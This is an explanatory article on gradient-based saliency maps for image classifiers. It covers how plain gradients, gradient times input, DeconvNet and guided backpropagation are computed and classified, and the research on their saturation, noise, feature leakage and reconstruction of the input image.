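# Gradient-based saliency methods: how they are classified, how they differ from model-agnostic explanation, and which models they apply to

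## What a gradient-based saliency map is, and why it is called a visualisation method

A gradient-based saliency map is a set of scores, usually displayed as a heatmap, that measure how sensitive one output of a trained machine-learning model is to each part of its input. Typically, the model is an image classifier and the input is a photograph. The map then has the same height and width as the photograph and is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the classifier's score the most. It is called "gradient-based" because the map's scores are derivatives or are calculated from derivatives. A similar technique already existed for Bayesian classifiers when *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought this one to the large image classifiers of the time. Many later methods follow the paper's approach.

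People use these maps to check what a classifier relies on. The Alan Turing Institute's *Gradient Saliency*, a short description of the technique, gives the example of a pneumonia detector. Bright pixels over inflamed lung tissue are reassuring, but bright pixels over a marker used to position the patient suggest the model has learned the wrong thing. *Gradient Saliency* also cautions that a map contains only local gradient information, which is not enough to show what caused the decision.

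### A trained network as a function

A trained neural network can be treated as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters as 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image classifier returns one number per class, called the class score or logit, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A last step often turns the scores into probabilities.

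In between, the network alternates two kinds of operation. The first multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. The second applies a nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the whole network as a series of nested steps of this kind. A network with two layers is f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2, where the W's are the weights and the b's are the biases. Training finds good values for the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

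A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs and one output:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The first layer multiplies each input by −1 and adds a bias of 1. ReLU is applied to the result, and the second layer multiplies by −1 and adds 1. When x1 + x2 is below 1, the two subtractions cancel and the output equals x1 + x2. When the sum is 1 or more, the input to ReLU is zero or negative, so ReLU returns zero and the output stays at 1.

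For the input (2, 0.5), the first layer yields 1 − (2 + 0.5) = −1.5, ReLU turns this into 0, and the output is 1. At the baseline (0, 0), a reference input for comparison, ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, and the output is 0. The function is flat at (2, 0.5), so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, even though the two inputs together have raised the output by 1 and an explanation might be expected to divide that rise between them. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this kind of unit as saturated and credits the point to a 2017 paper by Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje. Methods that agree on simpler functions give different scores in this example.

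### Derivatives and the backward pass

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and everything else stays the same. At (0.2, 0.3), where the sum is below the cap, the example function returns 0.5. Raising x1 to 0.21 raises the output to 0.51, so the derivative with respect to x1 is 1, and the same holds for x2. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to every input. For the photograph above, it has 150,528 entries.

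One could estimate these entries by nudging each input number in turn and rerunning the network, but this would take some 150,000 runs. The backward pass computes them all at once using the chain rule of calculus, by which the rates of successive steps multiply. The software first runs the network forwards and keeps the intermediate results. It then starts from the chosen class score and works back layer by layer, multiplying the derivatives from the output side by the local rate of each step. For a weighted sum, the local rate is the weight. For ReLU, it is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative. (At exactly zero, the function has a corner and no derivative, and the usual convention is to take 0.) In the example at (0.2, 0.3), the input to ReLU is 0.5, so its local rate is 1 and the rates multiply to −1 × 1 × −1 = 1, consistent with the result of the nudge.

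*Saliency Maps* illustrates the ReLU step with numbers. In the forward run, the inputs to four ReLU units are 1, 0, −1 and −10. In the backward run, the derivatives at the same units are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first is kept, so the result is 0.4, 0, 0, 0. The largest derivative, 1.1, is set to zero because its unit output zero in the forward run. Some later methods differ from the plain gradient only in this rule.

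### The gradient in training and the gradient in explanation

Training also uses the backward pass, so it is easy to confuse with computing a saliency map. During training, the software takes examples with known answers and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and biases, shifts each of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. To compute a saliency map, the software differentiates a class score with respect to the input and leaves the trained model unchanged. In the small example, this takes two derivatives, one for each input, while training takes five, one for each of the three weights and two biases.

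Simonyan and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their use of backpropagation with training. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that input features are scored at test time, without changing the model's parameters.

Gradient-based saliency maps are computed from a trained network, though a newcomer could easily think otherwise. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a field guide for beginners, has a table that describes gradient methods as showing relevance from the gradient that passes through the layers "during network training", and the phrase recurs in the text. Taken literally, this would rule out saliency maps for finished models. The phrase is best read as a slip, because the guide's own formulas differentiate the score of a trained network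 for a given input. *Saliency Maps* contains a milder slip, in which a sentence mentions the gradient of the loss although the formula below it correctly differentiates the class score.

Gradients with respect to a model's parameters are used for explanation as well as training. Zhang and colleagues also cover data attribution, which aims to identify the training examples that shaped a prediction, and several of its methods use gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters. To know what a "gradient method" computes, one has to know which quantity it differentiates and with respect to what.

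### The visualisation class

Ras and colleagues divide methods for explaining deep networks into three classes. Visualisation methods highlight the characteristics of an input that strongly influence the output. Model distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and the user then reads the simpler model. Intrinsic methods are networks designed to produce an explanation along with each output, for example through attention mechanisms, which compute explicit weights for the parts of the input.

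The guide divides visualisation methods into two groups. Backpropagation-based methods, which include gradient-based saliency, send a signal from the output back towards the input. Perturbation-based methods alter or remove part of the input and compare the network's output before and after. The standard example is sliding a grey patch across a photograph and recording how far the score falls.

The name of the class therefore describes what the user receives, whatever computation produces it. This is clearest where the guide separates perturbation from distillation, because some methods it classifies as distillation, such as LIME and SHAP, also work by hiding parts of the input. Ras and colleagues distinguish the two in that occlusion methods aim to make heatmaps, while distillation aims at a more general representation of the model's behaviour. The name also fits the history, since Simonyan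 and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to visualising image classifiers, and images were the natural first use.

The label "visualisation method" fits less well when the input is not an image. The same derivatives exist for a table of patient data or a paragraph of text. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) remark that for text one can simply print a number beside each word. In every case the method produces an attribution, which is a score for each input feature, and a heatmap is one way to display it.

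Three other distinctions apply across the guide's classes. Post hoc methods, such as saliency maps and distillation, are applied to a model after training. Wang and colleagues contrast these with ante hoc explanation, where the model is transparent from the start, as a decision tree is. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A saliency map is local because it applies to one input and one class, so another photograph of the same dog gets another map. A model-specific method needs the internals of the model, here the derivatives, whereas a model-agnostic method needs only the outputs for chosen inputs. The sliding grey patch is model-agnostic, and the field guide classes it as visualisation. A method can be both because "visualisation" describes the form of the explanation, while "model-agnostic" describes the access to the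 model that the method needs.

### Activation maximisation and maps of human attention

Activation maximisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, belongs to the guide's backpropagation group and uses the input gradient, but it does not produce a saliency map. It searches for an input that activates a chosen part of the network as much as possible. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to whole classes. They began with an image of zeros, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to the image, moved the image slightly in the direction that raised the score, and repeated. They maximised S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S(I) is the class score of the image I and λ sets the weight of a penalty on large pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the probability because the search can raise a probability just by lowering the other classes' scores.

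Activation maximisation produces an artificial picture of what counts as, for example, a goose for this network, often with several aspects of the animal's appearance mixed together. Because it uses no photograph, the method does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions, as Ras and colleagues note. It takes the derivative repeatedly and changes the input each time, whereas saliency mapping takes the derivative once, at a real input, which it leaves unchanged. Activation maximisation also fits poorly under the guide's definition of visualisation, since there is no given input whose characteristics it could highlight.

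The term "saliency map" has a second meaning. In vision research, it means a map of the places in a scene that draw people's eyes first, which researchers test against recordings of eye movements. A gradient-based map depends on a particular model, so a retrained classifier can yield a different map for the same photograph. Textbooks add to the confusion when they describe networks as if they could see. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". The network uses every pixel in its computation, and the gradient measures only how much the score would respond to a small change in each.

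### From scores to a picture

For a colour photograph, the input gradient has three numbers per pixel, each positive or negative, but a heatmap shows only one colour per pixel, so a method must reduce the three numbers to one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the sum of the absolute values. The choice can change the ranking of pixels. Suppose one pixel has the derivatives 0.1, −0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The first pixel ranks higher by the maximum (0.8 against 0.6), but the second ranks higher by the sum (1.7 against 1.0).

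Researchers disagree about whether to drop the signs. A positive derivative means that raising the pixel value would raise the class score, and a negative one means that lowering it would. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes separate maps for the two to keep this information. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the answer depends on the data. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. On the varied photographs of ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, so the sign depends more on the lighting than on the ball. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn that without signs the maps of two very different networks can look alike. *Sanity Checks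 for Saliency Maps* (2018) presents its maps both ways, which seems prudent.

The brightness scale also affects what a viewer can see. A few pixels usually have far larger scores than the rest, so if the largest score gets the brightest colour, almost everything else turns black. Sundararajan and colleagues measured this on a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat", using scores from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over many inputs. The plain rendering looked much like a picture of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. The pixels that made up 75% of the attribution included some with scores 25 times smaller than the maximum. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, those pixels had a level of about 10, which is hard to distinguish from black. Clipping every score above the 99th percentile to that percentile's value reduced the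 ratio from 25 to 5 and raised those pixels to a visible level of about 50. Smilkov and colleagues recommend the same cap.

Many pipelines process the map further. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a pipeline for brain scans that takes absolute values, blurs the map with a 4 mm filter, scales it to its 99th percentile, and hides everything below a threshold. The study varied this threshold from no cutoff to the 99th percentile. Some methods also multiply the scores by the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues observe that this produces sharper pictures, though the sharpness may come from the original image, and that pixels with a value of 0 can then never be highlighted. For example, if black is 0, the map can't highlight a black ball even when the model recognises it correctly.

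The last step is usually to overlay the map on the image. *CHiQPM* (2025) gives the common formula ColorMap(S / max(S)) · β + (1 − β) · I, where S is the map, I is the image and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. Dividing by the maximum gives the highest score the strongest colour even when all the scores are tiny, so the viewer cannot tell a strong response from a weak one. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) lists two drawbacks of the popular red-to-blue scale. Its colours interfere with those of the photograph, and unimportant regions stay visible and attract the eye. The alternative in that study blurs the image where the scores are low.

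Sundararajan and colleagues also tested how much rendering matters to experts. Five ophthalmologists examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and compared two renderings of the same underlying scores, with two doctors judging each photograph. On 87 images they preferred the plain rendering to a clipped one by about two to one. They more often marked the plain version as missing important features and the clipped version as highlighting irrelevant ones. On 51 images they preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped heatmap, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed more. The researchers had introduced clipping to fix dark maps, and they concluded that they had probably set it too aggressively. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it does not show which rendering leads to better diagnoses. But the scores were identical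 within each pair, so rendering alone accounts for the difference in how often the doctors marked a picture for either fault.

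## The plain input gradient

The simplest gradient-based saliency method displays the input gradient, with no averaging and no change to the backward pass. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it for classifiers in general and applied it to models other than neural networks. At the time, they wrote, only decision trees could be used to explain single predictions, while other techniques ranked features for a whole dataset. In one of their examples, a classifier separates points inside a right-angled triangle from points outside it. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along either of the two shorter edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, so the gradient there has one large entry.

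With two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability of the positive class. With more classes, they differentiate the probability that the predicted label is wrong, which reverses the signs of the gradient.

### From a linear model to a map

Simonyan and colleagues derived their version from a linear classifier, whose score for class c is S(I) = w · I + b. Here the size of each weight in w shows how strongly the corresponding pixel influences the score. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor approximation replaces it with a linear function:

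S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w is the derivative of S with respect to I at I₀.

For the example network at (0.2, 0.3), the output is 0.5 and both derivatives are 1, so the approximation is 0.5 + (x1 − 0.2) + (x2 − 0.3), which simplifies to x1 + x2. This is exact as long as x1 + x2 is at most 1. At (0.9, 0.9), the approximation gives 1.8, but the network returns 1.

The backward pass computes w, starting with a derivative of 1 at the logit of the chosen class, usually the highest-scoring one, and 0 at all the others. Reducing the three colour entries for each pixel to one score then gives the map. Each map takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. For their published pictures, Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph, so each picture took ten forward and ten backward passes.

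### Finding objects with the maps

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects. Their network had learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs labelled with a class but not with the object's location. They built a colour model of the object from the pixels above the 95th percentile of a map, and one of the background from those below the 30th. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then used the two models to divide the photograph into foreground and background. They took the largest connected piece of foreground as the object and the smallest box around it as the predicted location. They added the colour step because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

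In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, counting an image as an error if none of five guesses had both the right class and an accurate enough box. The winner, which unlike this method was trained on object locations, had 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before, also trained on locations but without a deep network, had 50.0%. On validation images, the right class was missing from the network's five guesses only 17.7% of the time, so most of the localisation errors probably came from the boxes.

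This is reasonable evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on objects, but weaker evidence that they explain the network's prediction. The score depends on the colour segmentation as well as the map, and a box around the dog would count as correct even if the network had relied on the leash.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The input gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature, but people often want to know a feature's contribution, or how much of the output it accounts for. The two differ even in a linear model. Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat, in thousands, as 3 × floor area + 20 × number of bathrooms. For a flat of 100 square metres with two bathrooms, the gradient is (3, 20), so the estimate is more sensitive to an extra bathroom than to an extra square metre. But floor area accounts for 300 of the estimated 340, and the bathrooms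 account for 40.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, which gives (300, 40). The result does not depend on the units. If the area is measured in square feet, the derivative falls from 3 to about 0.28 and the value rises from 100 to about 1,076, so the product is still 300.

In a nonlinear model, the product x · ∂f/∂x is the first-order Taylor estimate of how far the output would fall if the feature went to zero. At (0.2, 0.3), the example network has gradient (1, 1), so gradient times input gives (0.2, 0.3), which adds up to the output of 0.5. The estimate applies the slope at the input to a change that may be large, so it is only as accurate as the linear approximation over that distance. In ReLU networks, the simplest rule of relevance propagation, a method covered below, produces the same scores as gradient times input.

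Gradient times input also treats zero as the absence of a feature. Simonyan and colleagues trained on images centred at zero, where zero means the average colour. For a network like theirs, gradient times input would give no score to average-coloured pixels instead of black ones. It may also be unfaithful to the model. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, cite earlier tests in which gradient times input hardly changed when researchers randomised the model or its training labels, although the plain gradient passed those tests. This is probably because the product keeps the outlines of the image.

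### Saturation

At the running example's input (2, 0.5), the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Yet setting x1 to zero would halve the output, from 1 to 0.5. This problem is called saturation. The zeros are correct as a measure of sensitivity, since no small change to either input affects the output, but not of contribution. Integrated gradients, covered in a later section, deals with this by averaging gradients between the baseline and the input.

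Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their explanation vector becomes zero wherever the probability is flat, and probabilities flatten as a classifier becomes confident. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. This shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels does not change. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it does change the ranking. A saturated unit passes back no gradient while its neighbours still do, so the features that act through it rank lower.

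### Noise in deep networks

Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes them as noisy and cluttered. One possible cause is that the gradients of a ReLU network at nearby inputs become less similar as the network gets deeper. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built randomly weighted networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

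Their analysis assumes that, in each layer, half of the units are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both inputs in any pair. In a layer of N units, the usual random weights have variance 2/N. Going back one layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by N × 2/N × 1/2 = 1, but multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by N × 2/N × 1/4 = 1/2. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, which is below 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input. If these networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

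It is unclear how far this explains speckled maps. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why deep networks are hard to train. They analyzed networks before training and expected the problem to lessen as training proceeds. They also compared gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is variation between the pixels of one map. If the effect did persist after training, two nearly identical photographs could get unrelated maps. Shah and colleagues checked whether trained networks retain noise from their random starting weights. On four image datasets, the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger. The noise in trained networks' maps therefore seems to come from training. The usual remedy is to average gradients over many noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does.

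### Changing the logit gradient without changing the prediction

Saturation and noise both concern the gradient of a given function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, objected instead that the logits contain something the predictions do not depend on. A classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j). Any function g(x) can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

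Suppose a classifier has two logits, f1 = x1 and f2 = x2. The gradient of f1 is (1, 0), so the map for class 1 highlights only x1. Adding 3x2 − x1 to both logits gives f1 = 3x2 and f2 = 4x2 − x1. The difference f1 − f2 is still x1 − x2, so the class probabilities are unchanged for every input. But the gradient of f1 is now (0, 3), so the map highlights only x2.

The added function cancels out of the difference between two logits, the probability and the loss, so any of these can be differentiated instead. However, Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, where small disturbances can swamp it. They also note that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient a great deal while hardly changing its value. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance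 of gradient methods fluctuated depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities, and that explaining logits located the relevant region better.

The argument proves that logit gradients can be misleading, but ordinary training may not produce such gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the maps of ordinary networks look as sensible as they do. Their hypothesis treats exp(f_i(x)), suitably scaled, as the probability density of images of class i. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit is then the gradient of log p(x | y = i), which shows how to make the image more typical of class i. A feature shared by many classes could therefore have a large gradient without helping to distinguish them.

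They tested this with four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had standard training. The second was trained with score matching, which pushed the gradients of the logits towards those of the true image density, and the third with anti-score-matching, which pushed them away. The fourth was trained with gradient-norm regularisation, which penalised large gradients. To judge the density each network implied, they generated images by repeatedly following its gradient and measured how often a separately trained network recognised the intended class.

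| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the average colour of the image and measured the accuracy, which should fall little if those pixels are unimportant. It fell least for the score-matched and gradient-norm networks and most for the anti-score-matched one. The first two networks might just be less sensitive to replaced pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the standard network alone. The maps from those two networks identified its unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did. This is odd if a map is supposed to describe the model it comes from, and it supports the idea that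 much of what makes these maps useful is information about the data. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or at least to use them only with gradient-norm regularised or score-matched networks.

### Do large gradients mark the features that matter?

Shah and colleagues tested the assumption behind the maps directly, namely that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, builds on an earlier test by Sara Hooker and colleagues in which plain gradients did no better than random rankings. It keeps only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in every image, sets the rest to zero, trains a new network on the result and records its accuracy. It does the same with the k% of pixels that have the smallest gradients, and subtracts:

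DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value supports the assumption, a random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative value means that the low-ranked pixels were more informative. Without retraining, a network trained on whole images may fail on masked ones just because they are unfamiliar.

They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training changes each training image, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the loss, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Networks trained this way are called robust.

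The results for standard networks depended on the dataset. Fully connected networks had positive values on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but did no better than random on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). Residual networks had negative values on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when k was below about 40%. With three other architectures and k = 20%, standard training gave roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and adversarial training gave about 15. Robust networks had positive values on all four datasets, and a larger training budget raised those values further. On SVHN with k = 10%, they beat the standard networks by roughly 10 to 30 points.

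Standard residual networks did better for k below 50% when the ranking used the derivative multiplied by the sign of the input, which is closely related to gradient times input, than when it used absolute values, though they still did worse than robust ones.

DiffROAR assumes that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determines the class. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted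 both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the deciding feature appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In that dataset, each input is a row of blocks, and the signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. One classifier of the kind that training tends towards has a gradient that is the same size in every block of the first half and zero in the second. This gradient separates blocks that could hold the signal from blocks that never do, but does not show which block holds it in a given input.

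The difference between sensitivity and contribution helps explain leakage. Drawing a digit-like stroke over the square pattern might well change the score, so a large derivative there can be accurate. But it is not evidence that the pattern supported the prediction, and Shah and colleagues warn against reading it that way. In their experiments, they also found leakage in integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and occlusion, so replacing the plain gradient with one of these methods does not solve the problem.

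### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that addresses both lines of work. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which researchers picture as a thin surface, or manifold. Some changes to a photograph move along this surface and produce another plausible photograph, but most random changes leave it and produce speckle. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, the share of a model's response that comes from off-surface changes equals the share of its squared gradient that points off the surface. Therefore, if a model does not respond to off-surface changes, its gradient consists of plausible changes to the photograph.

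They also show that an ideal classifier's gradient would be confined to the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. This revises Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier account, in which the gradient should match the density of whole images, background included.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so the penalty alone does not explain why it would favour plausible changes. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the penalty conflicts with accuracy only along directions in which real photographs vary, and that sensitivity in the other directions is easier to remove. As they increased the penalty on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity to on-surface noise stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. Srinivas and colleagues also compared the networks' gradients with those of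 a diffusion model, which stood in for the ideal classifier. The resemblance rose to a peak at an intermediate penalty and then declined, so robust training improves the maps only up to a point. They do not rigorously prove that robust training favours off-surface robustness, and they note that where every part of an image helps to identify the class, even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight everything.

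In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard networks on ordinary images. Adversarial training also produces a different network, so a clear map from the robust version does not necessarily show what the standard network already in use relies on.

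## DeconvNet and guided backpropagation: changing the backward pass at each ReLU

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass at each ReLU unit, and their maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus presented DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) as a way to see which patterns the inner units of an image classifier respond to. In a convolutional network, each unit applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, to one patch of the image or of the layer below, and a layer applies the same filters to every patch. DeconvNet starts from the output of one unit, sets the other outputs in that layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches the pixels. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) describes how each layer applies transposed copies of its filters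 to the signal, along with a reversed version of the ReLU step.

Many convolutional networks also have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. To reverse this step, DeconvNet records where each maximum was in the forward pass and sends the signal back to that position. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues found that DeconvNet gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling, and proposed guided backpropagation. Both methods can also start from a class logit, which makes their maps directly comparable with the plain gradient.

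### The three rules

Let z be the number that enters a ReLU unit in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches the unit from the output side in the backward pass. The three methods differ in when they pass R on:

- The plain gradient passes R if z > 0, and otherwise passes 0.
- DeconvNet passes R if R > 0, and otherwise passes 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes R if both z > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise passes 0.

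Everything else in the backward pass is the same, so in a network without ReLU units all three methods give the same map. A small network shows the difference:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

At the input (2, 1), the three units receive 1, 3 and −1. The signals that reach them from the output are their weights in the sum, which are 1, −1 and 1.

| Unit | z | R | Plain gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
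|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resulting scores for (x1, x2) | | | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Near (2, 1) the last unit is off, so the function simplifies to (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = −2·x2. The gradient (0, −2) is therefore correct. Guided backpropagation gives x1 a score of 1, although a small change to x1 does not affect the output, and DeconvNet gives x2 a score of 0, although a small change to x2 does. Neither result is a derivative of the model, so the linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues used to justify the plain gradient does not support them.

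*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that negative signals are dropped because they come from units that lower the activation under study. What remains is supposed to be positive evidence. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, a pixel stands out only if at least one path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step.

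This condition excludes some positive evidence. In the network from the first section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), raising x1 lowers the ReLU unit's output, which raises the final output because the unit has a weight of −1. The overall effect is positive, but no path has a positive derivative at every step. The signal reaching the ReLU unit is always −1, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both block it and return (0, 0) for every input, including (0.2, 0.3), where the gradient is (1, 1).

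### Why the maps look sharp

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the maps look sharp because both methods partly reconstruct the input image. They begin with a randomly weighted network that has one convolutional layer, ReLU units and an output layer. The network has learned nothing, so a recognisable picture can only come from the method and the architecture.

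A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) and four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), illustrates the mechanism. The dot products of the filters with the patch are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so only the first two ReLU units are active. The backward pass gives the patch a sum of the filters, weighted by the signals from the ReLU units. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals from active units. If both signals are 1, the sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is a brighter copy of the patch. The plain gradient also keeps negative signals from active units, so signals of 1 and −1 give (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. DeconvNet keeps only positive signals, but from inactive units as well as active ones. If all four signals are 1, the filters cancel to (0, 0).

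With many random filters, the filters that respond to an image patch resemble it on average, so adding them with positive weights roughly reproduces the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that in this network guided backpropagation approximates the input image when there are enough filters, whichever logit it starts from. The plain gradient and DeconvNet give random noise. Max-pooling changes the result for DeconvNet. The largest value in a pooling region usually belongs to an active unit, so the switches send the signal mostly to active units, much as the forward condition in guided backpropagation does. This is consistent with the trouble Springenberg and colleagues had with DeconvNet in a network without max-pooling.

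The reconstruction also depends on small filters, since more filters are needed to average out the noise when each one is larger. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit's filter covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 such units, guided backpropagation gave a poorer picture of a cat than it did in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

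After training, the filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges in the first layer. Patches that activate no filter drop out of the map, leaving a partial copy of the image with much of the background missing. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering hardly depends on the class. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. The two maps differed far more for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The alteration changed the plain gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the other two.

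The proof covers only random networks. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues assume that any two units in the first fully connected layer have nearly the same map, and support this with histograms showing that two such units have similarly distributed weights. Units with similarly distributed weights can still have different maps, so the class comparisons are stronger evidence. Nie and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation looked much the same whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random, but filtered out more of the image as more of the convolutional layers had trained weights.

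### Randomising the weights and the labels

Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noted that an edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, produces images very similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the classifier used the bird. If a map depends on what the model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

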